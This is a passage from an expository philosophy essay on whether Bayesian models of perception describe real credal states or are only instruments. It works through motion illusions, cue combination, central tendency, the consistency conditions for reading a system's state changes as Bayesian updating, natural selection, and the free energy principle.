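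The model has one free parameter, the ratio σ/σ_P. Weiss and colleagues adjusted it for each experiment, but the pattern of illusions hardly depends on its value. They varied it over two orders of magnitude, and no setting made the model more accurate about thin rhombuses than about fat ones. The model also accounts for several illusions with crossed gratings, and for faint lines that move up but appear to move down. It predicts the exact size of the Thompson effect less well. People's judgements depend mainly on the ratio between two patterns' contrasts, whereas the simple model predicts that the overall level matters too.

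Weiss and colleagues say that they have no direct evidence for the slow-speed prior. The illusions also don't determine how wide the posterior is. As in the octopus task, doubling the standard deviations of both the prior and the likelihood doubles the posterior's width but leaves every estimate unchanged. The model's success in predicting what people see therefore supports, at most, a posterior with a particular mean. Researchers have since estimated the prior and the likelihood separately from people's speed judgements, but only by assuming that people combine the two in a Bayesian way. Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs similarly relied on a theory of how people choose.

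### From success to truth

Rescorla defends realism about Bayesian models of perception as part of a realist attitude to science in general. Physicists believe in subatomic particles because theories that posit them explain so much. Similarly, if a Bayesian model explains a wide range of illusions, we have reason to think that something like its prior exists. According to the realist, the prior and the likelihood, together with the light reaching the eye, cause a posterior, which in turn causes what we see. The instrumentalist accepts only that certain patterns of light lead to certain percepts.

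Few instrumentalists about Bayesian models are also instrumentalists about electrons, and Rescorla sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently. Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, suggest a reason. They compare the argument from success with the "no-miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, according to which it would be a miracle if a false theory predicted so well. But we already know of many non-Bayesian procedures that produce the same outputs as a Bayesian one, so it would be no miracle if a Bayesian model predicted well without being true of the process.

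Some critics also complain that Bayesian models explain little because nobody has explained where their priors come from. Rescorla replies that Darwin's theory of natural selection was a powerful explanation even though Darwin didn't know how heredity worked. This is a good reply, because a theory can be incomplete and still explain a lot. But it doesn't address whether people have a slow-speed prior at all, which is the other worry.

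We can test the argument from success on the counting machine. An observer who sees only its forecasts can model it as a Bayesian with two hypotheses and equal priors. This model is simple and predicts every forecast exactly, so by the argument from success, the observer has reason to believe that after two heads the machine holds credences of 0.845 and 0.155 in the two hypotheses. Yet the machine stores only the number 2, and the observer would reach the same conclusion about the table machine.

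This doesn't refute Rescorla, who says only that success gives us a reason to believe in credal states. What we find inside the machine could outweigh that reason. A realist could also insist that the number 2 encodes a posterior. Rescorla allows credal states to be implicit in this way, since no brain could list the probability of every possible speed. But then whether the counting machine has credal states depends on what counts as encoding, and the argument from success doesn't help us answer that.

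### Judging height by sight and touch

In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès use a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks to argue for instrumentalism. Participants judged which of two ridges was taller by touch, by sight, or by both. The visual display had four levels of noise. Ernst and Banks measured how much people's judgements varied with each sense alone, then predicted how much they should vary with both.

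The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each one in inverse proportion to its variance. If the variance is 1 for sight and 4 for touch, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either sense alone. People's judgements came close to what this rule predicts.

Colombo and Seriès point out that Ernst and Banks based their model on general considerations about information processing, not on data about the mechanisms of sight or touch. The model's success shows that people combine the two senses efficiently, but a system could do that by regression or by looking up the answer, without representing any probabilities. The neuroscientists David Knill and Alexandre Pouget had suggested that experiments like Ernst and Banks's were perhaps the most persuasive evidence that brains compute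 with probability distributions.

This experiment is weaker evidence for that than it first appears, because Ernst and Banks's calculation doesn't use a prior. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, note that one can justify it in Bayesian terms only by adding an improper prior. A statistician who rejected priors would make the same predictions.

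Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 wouldn't explain the results either, since the best weights change with the noise. Something in the participants must have responded to how reliable their vision was. Colombo and Seriès think it is still an open question whether that amounts to representing a probability. Their instrumentalism is provisional, since they say we could learn that the brain is Bayesian if Bayesian models also made informative, successful predictions about neural mechanisms.

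### Are there any serious rivals?

Rescorla agrees that a system could simulate Bayesian inference without carrying it out. But it is also possible that there are no subatomic particles and that the universe merely behaves as if there were. Physicists don't worry about that possibility, and would take it seriously only if someone turned it into a theory as powerful as their own. According to Rescorla, nobody has produced a non-Bayesian model that explains as much as the motion model.

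Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, offer a different explanation of the motion illusions. They trained a small neural network to classify the speed and direction of moving images, using 64,000 short clips made from 200 photographs. The clips covered eight speeds in equal numbers, so the network could not learn that slow motion is more common. They found that speed and contrast are related in moving natural images, as one would expect, because a fast-moving patch takes in more of a scene in the same time and so tends to include both brighter and darker points. From tests on human observers, they concluded that people's knowledge of this relationship, rather than a prior for slow speeds, explains the illusions.

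If they are right, the model of Weiss and colleagues predicted many illusions correctly with the wrong prior. That is a problem for anyone who infers the prior from the predictions, but less so for the view that perception is Bayesian in some way. The network was trained with log loss, which rewards it for outputting posteriors. A Bayesian could also drop the slow-speed prior and put the new finding into the likelihood, which can express a relationship between speed and contrast.

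Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) raise a more general challenge in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*. Bayesians often argue that because minds have to cope with uncertainty, Bayesian models best explain how they do it. Colombo and colleagues object that this argument doesn't compare Bayesian models with other mathematical theories of uncertainty, five of which they discuss.

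One of the five uses *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions. Someone who has no idea how many of each coin are in the bag might give the 0.7 coin every prior from 0.3 to 0.7 at once, and each prior would lead to its own posterior. Another, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets someone assign support to "one of these two coins" without dividing it between them.

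Colombo and colleagues deny that the Bayesian approach is simpler, more unifying or more rational than these alternatives, and say it is debatable whether the evidence favours it. They suggest that it is popular partly because statistics and machine learning offer ready-made tools for it. They recommend being agnostic about whether Bayesian models are true.

To rival Weiss and colleagues' model, though, a defender of imprecise probabilities would have to use that mathematical framework to derive the rhombus illusion. These alternative theories also describe degrees of belief or support, so if one of them replaced the Bayesian approach, we might still conclude that people have inner states of uncertainty, but ones that don't obey the laws of probability.

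Agnosticism is sensible for an observer who can't open the counting machine. But the argument from rival frameworks would make the same observer agnostic about the posterior machine, which does store probabilities. Although the argument can keep us from drawing a conclusion too early, we can't use it to determine which machines are Bayesian.

### Pea plants and lecterns

Block, who devised the conversation machine, also defends instrumentalism about Bayesian models of perception. Behaving like a Bayesian is useful, so we can expect evolution to favour it. But natural selection acts on an organism's behaviour, whatever process produces it. Block therefore calls evolution a "pro-instrumentalist mechanism".

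The main example is an experiment in Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh's *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016). They divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, which was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. This is roughly what *risk sensitivity theory* predicts. An organism should avoid a variable supply if it can live well on a steady one, but has a reason to risk it if the steady supply is too small.

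Block observes that the plants behave as if they represented both the average level of nutrients and its variability. Since they have no nervous system, we can be fairly sure that they represent neither. So our perceptual systems might also behave in a Bayesian way without representing probabilities.

An invented example shows how a plant might switch from favouring variable nutrient levels to avoiding them, even though its roots respond only to the current level. Suppose that at nutrient levels of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, a root grows by 0, 1, 5, 8, 10 and 11 millimetres a week. In poor soil, a constant level of 2 produces 1 millimetre a week, while alternating between 0 and 4 produces an average of 2.5. In rich soil, a constant level of 8 produces 10 millimetres, while alternating between 6 and 10 produces an average of 9.5. The experimenters suggest that non-linear effects of nitrogen may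 account for some of their results.

Rescorla agrees that the plants have no credal states, but thinks the example proves little. Root growth is sensitive to the objective probabilities of nutrient levels, which are facts about the pots. A system can be sensitive to an objective probability without having a subjective one. For example, a machine's output could depend on how often a biased coin lands heads without the machine having any degrees of belief.

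Moreover, we can describe anything in Bayesian terms. Rescorla adapts an example from Dennett, in which we "explain" why a lectern stays where it is by saying that it wants to be in the best place in the universe and is confident that it is already there. The description fits, but it adds nothing to the physical explanation that objects at rest stay at rest unless a force moves them. A Bayesian description of the pea plants would probably also add nothing once we understood their physiology, and nobody has even proposed a prior or a likelihood for them. By contrast, the motion model makes precise predictions about many different displays, and those predictions would be hard to get any other way.

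Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting what something will do. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then assume that it will act rationally. This works well for people and chess computers, but gains us nothing for a lectern, which is Dennett's example. *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* notes that, for Dennett, the intentional stance reveals real patterns that we would miss if we described only a system's design or its physics. This makes Dennett hard to classify as a realist or an instrumentalist. On such a view, a credence can be real even if no part of the system explicitly encodes a probability.

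*Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* develops a related view, that the power to produce rational inferences is essential to a credence. Systems that use different algorithms could share a credence, but a system that could draw almost none of the inferences it should would have no beliefs. The counting machine would probably fail this test. It revises its forecasts correctly, but it can't use new information about the bag, say which coin is more probable, or do anything else a person with the same credence could.

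The lectern test gives a less clear result. An engineer who has the counting machine's formula can predict all its forecasts without mentioning hypotheses, just as a physicist can predict that the lectern will stay put. But the Bayesian description explains something the formula doesn't, which is why the machine forecasts well for coins from this bag and badly for others. The Bayesian description is therefore more useful for the counting machine than for the lectern, although it explains this by how the formula suits the bag, which doesn't require the machine to have credal states.

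Rescorla sees no reason why evolution should favour simulating Bayesian inference over carrying it out. But Block's argument doesn't require evolution to favour simulation. If natural selection favours neither, the usefulness of Bayesian behaviour gives us no reason to expect one more than the other.

### The argument from altered priors

Rescorla also argues from how people's responses change. When experimenters alter the statistics of the environment, people's perceptions often shift as they would if they had learned a new prior. For example, people see shapes differently after misleading sights and touches suggest an unusual direction of light, and they judge speeds differently after exposure to fast-moving patterns. A realist can explain these changes by saying that people have learned a new prior. An instrumentalist can record that the mapping from inputs to outputs has changed, but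 has no obvious explanation of why it changed in that way.

A common example is *central tendency*. When people judge a series of lengths, durations or distances, they overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones, so their answers are drawn towards the average of the series. *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference* notes that people therefore judge the same stimulus differently in different series. A Bayesian would say that people learn a prior from the series and combine it with a noisy measurement.

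Block replies that whatever allows a system to simulate having a prior might also allow it to simulate a change of prior. Rescorla answers that this is only a possibility, and that only a specific explanation that is at least as good can defeat an argument for the best explanation. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its responses according to the rewards they bring. But in 2011 Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer found central tendency when people reproduced distances and turns in virtual reality, even though they received no feedback after a few practice trials, so no reward could have taught them to shift their answers.

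The lack of feedback does count against reinforcement learning, but a much simpler device could also produce central tendency. Suppose a machine keeps a running average of the distances it has measured, and always reports 0.8 times its current measurement plus 0.2 times that average. It will report 10 metres as 9.6 in a session where the distances average 8 metres, and as 10.8 in a session where they average 14. It needs no feedback, and the instrumentalist can explain exactly why its answers change.

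We can distinguish this machine from a Bayesian by changing how much the distances vary. If measurements have a standard deviation of 1 metre and the distances have a standard deviation of 2 metres, a Bayesian gives the measurement a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, the same as the machine. If the standard deviation of the distances doubles to 4 metres, the Bayesian's weight rises to 16/17, or about 0.94, because the average is now a poorer guide, while the machine's weight stays at 0.8. So central tendency alone doesn't establish that someone has a prior. It would be better evidence if the strength of the effect changed with the spread of the stimuli and the noise in the measurements, and Rescorla reports that Bayesian models closely match its strength in different situations.

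We could improve the machine by having it also record the spread of past distances and adjust its weight accordingly. It would then match the Bayesian in both sessions. But it would also store an average and a spread learned from the environment, and combine them with the measurements, weighting each by its reliability. The realist can say that this is what it is to have a prior. So an instrumentalist who takes up Rescorla's challenge and builds a better rival may end up building something the realist would accept as having a prior.

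The details of Petzschner and Glasauer's own model are less secure. It assumes that people update their prior after each trial, and it fits the central tendency well. But *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* reanalyses the data and finds that people's answers also depend on the preceding trial in a way the model doesn't capture. The paper proposes that people differ in how much they expect successive stimuli to be related, so the revised account still explains their answers by their beliefs. However, the original model predicted one effect well while misdescribing how people's expectations change from trial to trial.

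This argument separates machines that the argument from success could not. The counting machine has the original bag's prior built into its formula, so it would not adjust if someone refilled the bag with nine 0.7 coins for every 0.3 coin. Now suppose we change its formula to

0.3 + 0.4 / (1 + r × (3/7)^d)

where r is the ratio of 0.3 coins to 0.7 coins, and let the machine estimate r. It tosses many coins from the bag, each of them a large number of times, and counts how many end with more tails than heads and how many end with more heads than tails. It then sets r to the first count divided by the second. As the bag changes, r approaches 1/9, and the machine's forecast before the first toss of a new coin rises from 0.5 to 0.66. Nobody has to tell it which coins it has seen.

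The argument from altered priors rules out the original counting machine and supports ascribing a prior to the new one. That seems right, because the number r does the job of a prior in a Bayesian calculation. It depends on what is in the bag and affects how the machine treats every later coin. The argument gives less support for ascribing a posterior, because the new machine still goes straight from r and d to a forecast, and it is debatable whether any of its states assigns 0.845 to a hypothesis. Rescorla thinks similar arguments work for likelihoods and posteriors, but each would need its own evidence.

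### Bayesian models as a way to find hypotheses

Zednik and Jäkel think that cognitive scientists can use Bayesian models productively without settling this dispute. They treat a Bayesian model as a starting point for finding out how a system works. In an example from their later paper, people sort bars of different lengths into two equally common categories. The bars in category A have an average length of 10 centimetres and those in category B an average of 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. A Bayesian would calculate the posterior for each category and choose the more probable one. For a 12-centimetre bar, the posterior for B is about 0.88.

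Anyone who answers "A" for bars shorter than 11 centimetres and "B" for longer ones will give the same answers as the Bayesian model, without needing to know how common each category is or how much the bars vary. The Bayesian analysis therefore suggests at least two hypotheses about what people do, and Zednik and Jäkel insist that its success is not evidence for one over the other. They criticise a well-known neuroscience paper for claiming that near-optimal behaviour "implies" that neurons represent probability distributions.

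To decide between the hypotheses, researchers need to test cases where the predictions differ. For instance, they could make category A more common and see how people adjust. People's mistakes are sometimes more informative than their successes. In a 2010 study of how people sort objects into categories, Adam Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms that approximate the same Bayesian model. Their results favoured a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited number of guesses and revises them as each object arrives. Because the number of guesses is limited, the algorithm's conclusions can depend on the order of the objects, as people's can, whereas an exact Bayesian who regarded the order as irrelevant would reach the same conclusions in any order.

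Zednik and Jäkel also describe how researchers adjust a Bayesian model that doesn't fit. If people answer "A" too often, a researcher can suppose that they believe A is more common, or that they find the button for A easier to press. Such adjustments can lead to discoveries, but they weaken the argument from success, because a model that could have fitted many results gains little support from fitting the actual ones. This objection applies less to the motion model, since no setting of its one parameter would have reversed the rhombus illusion.

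### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that philosophers have conflated two questions. One is whether a model covers only a system's inputs and outputs (a *black-box* model) or also the process between them (a *mechanistic* model). The other is whether we should take the model to describe the world (realism) or just use it as a tool (instrumentalism). Williams and Drayson think either kind of model can go with either attitude, though philosophers tend to assume that black-box models go with instrumentalism and mechanistic models with realism.

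A black-box model can give a real explanation. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, and biologists have explained this by 17 being prime. A predator with a four-year cycle would meet these cicadas only once every 68 years, but it would meet every generation of cicadas with a 16-year cycle. If this is correct, it explains why real cicadas have a 17-year cycle without describing how they track the years. Conversely, a neuroscientist could model a circuit as multiplying priors by likelihoods while regarding "prior" and "likelihood" as convenient labels for patterns of activity.

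We can be realists in this broader sense about the counting machine. Its forecasts are the best ones for this bag, whatever anyone's interests are, and this could explain why its owner wins bets. But this is a fact about the machine's inputs and outputs, and it is also true of the table machine for every history on its list. It doesn't follow that either machine has credal states, which the realism Rescorla defends would require.

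The distinction also matters for interpreting what scientists write. In 2026, researchers collected 6,941 sentences from 211 peer-reviewed articles on Bayesian models of cognition, each making a claim about what such models explain. Three large language models scored each sentence on one scale for realism and another for instrumentalism. The researchers had first tested the method on 250 sentences that an expert had scored by hand. The language models agreed moderately well with the expert on each sentence's category and somewhat better on its exact score.

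On average, 160 of the articles (76%) leaned towards instrumentalism, 39 (18%) towards realism, and 12 (6%) towards neither. But many articles contained both kinds of language. Only about a third of the variation in scores was between articles, and the rest was between sentences in the same article. Publication year made no clear difference.

These figures measure how scientists write and are not evidence of who is right. They may also exaggerate how many scientists are instrumentalists, because the scoring treated realism as the view that Bayesian models describe the mind's actual mechanism. A scientist who writes that a model covers only the problem people are solving, and leaves the mechanism for later work, could be scored as an instrumentalist without doubting that people have credal states. Articles on perception and movement scored about 8 to 10 points more realist than articles on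 higher-level thought. Rescorla thinks Bayesian models have explained the most about perception and movement, and most of the evidence for altered priors comes from those areas.

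## When do a system's state changes count as Bayesian updating?

Without its output formula, the counting machine no longer makes forecasts. It only adds 1 to its count after a head and subtracts 1 after a tail. But Bayes' rule constrains how beliefs change as well as what they predict, so we can still ask whether the count changes as a Bayesian's beliefs would.

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start with a device and test mathematically whether its state changes count as Bayesian updating under any model of the world. Engineers usually work in the other direction, starting with a model of the world and designing a device to keep track of it.

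### Reading states as beliefs

In their account, a *machine* consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and an update rule. The rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and input. The counter's states are the whole numbers, its inputs are heads and tails, and its rule is deterministic.

An *interpretation* adds three things that are not part of the machine: a set of hypotheses about the world, a model that gives each input a probability under each hypothesis, and an *interpretation map* that assigns each state a probability distribution over the hypotheses. An observer reads this distribution as the machine's belief. The interpretation is *consistent* if the belief assigned to the next state is always the Bayesian update, on the input, of the belief assigned to the current state.

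Suppose that everything is finite and that the true hypothesis doesn't change over time. Then an interpretation is consistent if, for every hypothesis h, and every state y′ that the machine could enter from state y after input s,

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = P(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

Here ψ is the interpretation map. The prior, ψ(h | y), is the probability of h that the observer reads off the present state, and the posterior, ψ(h | y′), is the probability of h that the observer reads off the next state. The model is φ, and φ(s | h) is the likelihood of the input under h. P(s | y) is the probability of the input before it arrives, which is the average of φ(s | h) over the hypotheses, weighted by ψ(h | y). Dividing both sides of the equation by P(s | y) gives Bayes' theorem.

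If P(s | y) is 0, both sides are 0 and the machine may move to any state. For example, if someone is certain that their coin has two heads and then sees it land tails, Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what they should believe next.

### One counter, many posteriors

For a bag of 0.7 and 0.3 coins, the obvious interpretation map gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 1/(1 + (3/7)^d), which is 0.845 at d = 2. If the next toss lands heads, the left side of the condition is 0.845 × 0.7, or 0.591. The right side is the probability of heads, 0.638, times the map's value at d = 3, 0.927, which is also 0.591. The condition holds for every d because a head multiplies the odds on the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and so does adding 1 to d.

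But the same reasoning works for a bag of 0.6 and 0.4 coins. A head then multiplies the odds on the 0.6 coin by 3/2, so the map 1/(1 + (2/3)^d) is consistent too. Under this interpretation, d = 2 means a posterior of 0.692.

| d | Posterior for the 0.7 coin (rival: 0.3) | Forecast of heads | Posterior for the 0.6 coin (rival: 0.4) | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
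| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.671 | 0.771 | 0.554 |

Virgo and colleagues use the same counter as an example, but for coins whose probability of heads is 0.75 or 0.25, so d = 2 means a posterior of 0.9. Unequal priors give further consistent maps. The hypotheses could also be about whether a patient has a disease, and the inputs could be results of a test that comes out positive for 70% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it.

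The counter's outputs can favour one of these interpretations over another, but its movements don't. If we restore the original formula, the machine forecasts 0.638 at d = 2, which fits the 0.7 and 0.3 coins. A forecast of 0.538 would fit the 0.6 and 0.4 coins. Forecasts still leave some choice of hypotheses, as an earlier section showed. An observer also needs the outputs to interpret the posterior machine. Someone who saw only how its stored weights change could read a weight of 0.845 as a posterior of 0.692 for a 0.6 coin.

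The condition excludes some interpretations. Suppose we read d as a belief about whether a coin has a bias of 0.7 or is fair, with equal priors. A head followed by a tail has a probability of 0.21 on the first hypothesis and 0.25 on the second, so the posterior for the 0.7 coin should fall from 0.5 to 0.457. But the counter is back at 0, and a map must give the same probability there as before, so no map satisfies the condition. For two coins with different biases, the counter can stand for a changing belief only if the biases add up to 1.

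A machine that keeps more information about its inputs can be interpreted in more ways. In another of Virgo and colleagues' examples, a machine counts heads and tails separately. An observer can read the two counts as a posterior over every bias from 0 to 1, or read the difference between them as a posterior over two coins.

In the extreme case, a machine records the full history, as the table machine does. Different histories always lead to different states, so an observer can choose any hypotheses, likelihoods and prior, calculate the posterior after each history, and assign it to the corresponding state. This assignment is consistent by construction, so a tape recorder passes the test for every model of its inputs, even though the observer does all the inference.

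### Trivial interpretations and false beliefs

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation. If there is only one hypothesis, its probability is 1 in every state, and the condition holds whatever the machine does.

Some machines have no better interpretation than this. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine could move from any state to any other after any input, every consistent interpretation assigns the same belief to all its states. For any state and any input that is possible there under the model, the condition fixes a single posterior, which every state the machine might enter must carry. Since the machine might enter any of its states, they all carry the same belief.

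This result is hard to apply to real devices. A counter with finitely many positions might have a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to a random position after each toss. It would have only trivial interpretations, even though it almost always behaves like a perfect counter, because the condition depends on which transitions are possible and not on how probable they are. A counter that stops at 100 also fails under the two-coin interpretation, because at 100 another head should raise the posterior but can't change the state. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, and we would need them for most physical systems.

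A consistent belief can also be false, because the condition involves only the machine's own transitions and holds whatever produces the inputs. If someone feeds the counter 100 tosses of a fair coin, it will often end up 10 or more away from zero. At d = 10, the first interpretation gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.9998, which follows correctly from its model even though the model is false. Virgo and colleagues allow for this deliberately, since a system that reasons well in one environment might be placed in another.

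### Does a rock update its beliefs?

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) compares the question of when a physical system has a Bayesian prior to the question of when it computes, which philosophers have also debated. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract computer with finitely many states. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

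We can apply Putnam's method to the counter. Suppose two tosses land heads, so the counter goes from 0 to 1 to 2. A rock also changes slightly from minute to minute, so we can label its state before the tosses "0", its state after the first "1" and its state after the second "2". Under this labelling, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the counter. If d = 2 represents a posterior of 0.845, it seems that the rock's final state does too.

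David Chalmers replied that implementing a computation also depends on what *would* have happened. If the second toss had landed tails, the counter would have returned to 0, but the rock would still have entered the state labelled "2".

The consistency condition includes this requirement because it covers every input that could arrive in each state. The rock's next state is the same after heads as after tails, so its posterior would have to be the same too. A prior is the average of the posteriors that might follow it, so the rock's posterior would have to equal its prior. No observer could therefore consistently interpret the rock as learning which coin was drawn.

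Chalmers recognised that an object with a dial and a record of its inputs could still meet the requirement for any finite automaton, so he added that separate parts of a computation's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. The tape recorder poses the same problem for Bayesian interpretations. The consistency condition distinguishes counters from rocks, but it has no such addition, so it can't distinguish a machine that infers from one that only stores its inputs.

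### Natural selection

Suppose half the plants in a field belong to variety A and half to variety B. In a wet year, each A plant leaves seven offspring and each B plant leaves three. In a dry year, each A plant leaves three and each B plant leaves seven. The parents then die. After one wet year, 70% of the plants are A, and after two, 84.5% are. These shares equal the posterior machine's weights after one head and two heads.

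They match because of the *replicator equation*, a basic model of natural selection:

new share of a variety = old share × its fitness / average fitness

The discrete-time replicator equation is Bayes' theorem with population shares as probabilities and fitness as likelihood. Harper set out this correspondence in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). Campbell takes it literally in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016). Campbell defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update, and concludes that natural selection is a counterexample to the view that only minds perform Bayesian inference.

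However, Bayesian updating corresponds to only some cases of selection. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi shows that Bayesian updating is an especially simple case of the replicator equation, in which fitness doesn't depend on how common each variety is. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also notes that the replicator equation is more general than Bayesian updating.

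Predators that hunt whichever variety of prey is more common can make a variety's fitness depend on its share of the population. Suppose there are two varieties, A and B, and each one's fitness equals the other's share. Then A's share goes to 50% in one generation whether it starts at 80% or 90%. To make the same changes, a Bayesian would need a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4 in the first case and 1 to 9 in the second, but a likelihood can't depend on how probable the hypothesis already is.

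Even with constant fitnesses, the shares may not behave like probabilities. If A leaves more offspring than B in both wet and dry years, A's share will rise every year. But no observation model with only those two outcomes lets both of them raise a Bayesian's confidence in the same hypothesis.

Mutation also breaks the simple correspondence, because it can bring back a lost variety, while a Bayesian who gives a fixed hypothesis a probability of zero can never raise it by updating. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes how researchers have restored the correspondence by using *filtering*, which is inference about something that changes over time. If 1% of each variety's offspring belong to the other variety, the shares change like the beliefs of someone who thinks there is a 1% chance after each toss that the coin has been swapped for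 the other kind.

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out that the correspondence also requires an infinite population, so real selection is at best approximately Bayesian. In a field of 20 plants, luck affects which seeds survive. If the varieties can also mutate into one another, any mix of them could follow any other, whether the year is wet or dry. Virgo and colleagues' theorem implies that such a population has only trivial interpretations.

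Even if we accept the idealisation, Campbell's definition makes selection a kind of inference only by doing the same for systems that few people would describe that way. Suppose two funds bet all their money on each coin toss, at odds that double the winning stake. One always puts 70% on heads and 30% on tails, and the other does the reverse. If they start with equal amounts, the first fund will have 84.5% of their combined money after two heads. Neither fund changes its strategy, and nobody needs to calculate their combined total. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* makes the general point that many systems grow in proportion to their size and share a fixed total without being instances of Bayesian inference.

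### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* makes a much broader claim. It applies to systems that remain distinct from their surroundings, as a cell does. The boundary is a set of states called a *Markov blanket*. Once we know these states, knowing the system's internal states gives us no further information about the external ones. According to the principle, the internal states will behave as if they were inferring the external ones.

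Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, derive a version of this for systems in a *steady state*, where the probability of each overall configuration is constant over time. They conclude that internal states "look as if they perform variational Bayesian inference". Variational inference approximates a posterior by choosing, from a limited family, the distribution that minimises a quantity called *free energy*.

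In one example from Da Costa and colleagues, the external state, the blanket and the internal state are each a single number fluctuating around zero. When the blanket is at 2, the external and internal states both average −1. A *synchronisation map* pairs the average internal state with the average external state for the same blanket state, and here the two are always equal. Da Costa and colleagues then assign each internal state a belief about the external state, in the form of a bell curve centred on the external state that the map pairs with it. For an internal state of −1, the curve is centred on −1 and has a variance of 1/2, which is exactly the posterior for the external state when the blanket is at 2.

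But the internal state is rarely exactly at its average. With the blanket at 2, it varies around −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, the same as the posterior's. An internal state of −0.3 would correspond to a belief centred on −0.3, although nothing about the outside world justifies the shift from −1. Da Costa and colleagues state that the belief equals the posterior only when the internal state is at its expected value. The example is also symmetrical, so we could equally say that the environment appears to infer the system's internal state.

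This test differs from the consistency condition, which requires each belief to follow from the one before it. Virgo and colleagues find something like an interpretation map in Da Costa and colleagues' work, but say it isn't clear whether the beliefs it assigns obey any consistency condition. The free energy principle derives the model from the real statistics of the system and its surroundings, so it needs an assumption such as a steady state. The consistency condition needs no such assumption because it allows the model to be wrong.

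*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined the principle's assumptions in very simple systems, whose parts affect one another weakly and linearly. Aguilera and colleagues found that the required conditions hold only for a narrow range of parameters, and that those systems lack the asymmetries between perception and action expected in living things.

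They also criticise the step from averages to inference. The average movement of a system's internal states, over all occasions with the same blanket state, isn't enough to predict how they will move on a particular occasion, because that also depends on what happened earlier. Similarly, knowing that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average does little to help us predict what one animal will do next.

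Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts most of these derivations but denies that they are fatal, and conjectures that a version of the principle based on whole trajectories would avoid the problems. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that this version resolves several objections because it doesn't assume a steady state. The paper also addresses things with moving boundaries, such as flames, which critics had offered as counterexamples.

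Another objection resembles the one about Putnam's rock. If observers can decide where the Markov blanket is after the fact, they can redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the principle hard to refute. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a study of simulated chemical spots that copy themselves, calls this the "Markov blanket trick". The trajectory version doesn't remove this worry by itself, because someone still has to show that a particular boundary exists and that calling the result inference adds something to the physics.

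### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

Later work applies interpretation maps to systems that act. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a goal to the interpretation and checks whether the system's actions are the best ones for that goal, given the beliefs the map assigns. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assign systems states that combine beliefs and desires. They show that, if we set aside limits on a system's cognitive capacity, it is always permissible to attribute beliefs to it that update in a suitably Bayesian way.

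According to the *internal model principle* in control theory, a controller that cancels out a regular disturbance must, under certain assumptions, contain a model of what causes it. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every such model leads to a consistent Bayesian interpretation in which beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

For example, suppose an office's heating needs follow a 28-day cycle and a timer tracks only the day of the week. An observer can read the timer's "Tuesday" state as the belief that today is one of the cycle's four Tuesdays. The next day, the belief moves to the four Wednesdays. These updates are consistent, but no observation affects them. A clock can therefore be interpreted non-trivially as tracking something that changes by itself, even though, like the rock, it can't learn which coin someone drew.

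Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any deterministic system that keeps itself or its surroundings within a desired range as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had argued in 1970 that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, but their proof covered only some regulators.

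For example, suppose a thermostat switches a room's heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. If the heater starts on at 19 or 20 degrees, it will be on only at 19 or 20 and off only at 20 or 21. We can therefore read "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

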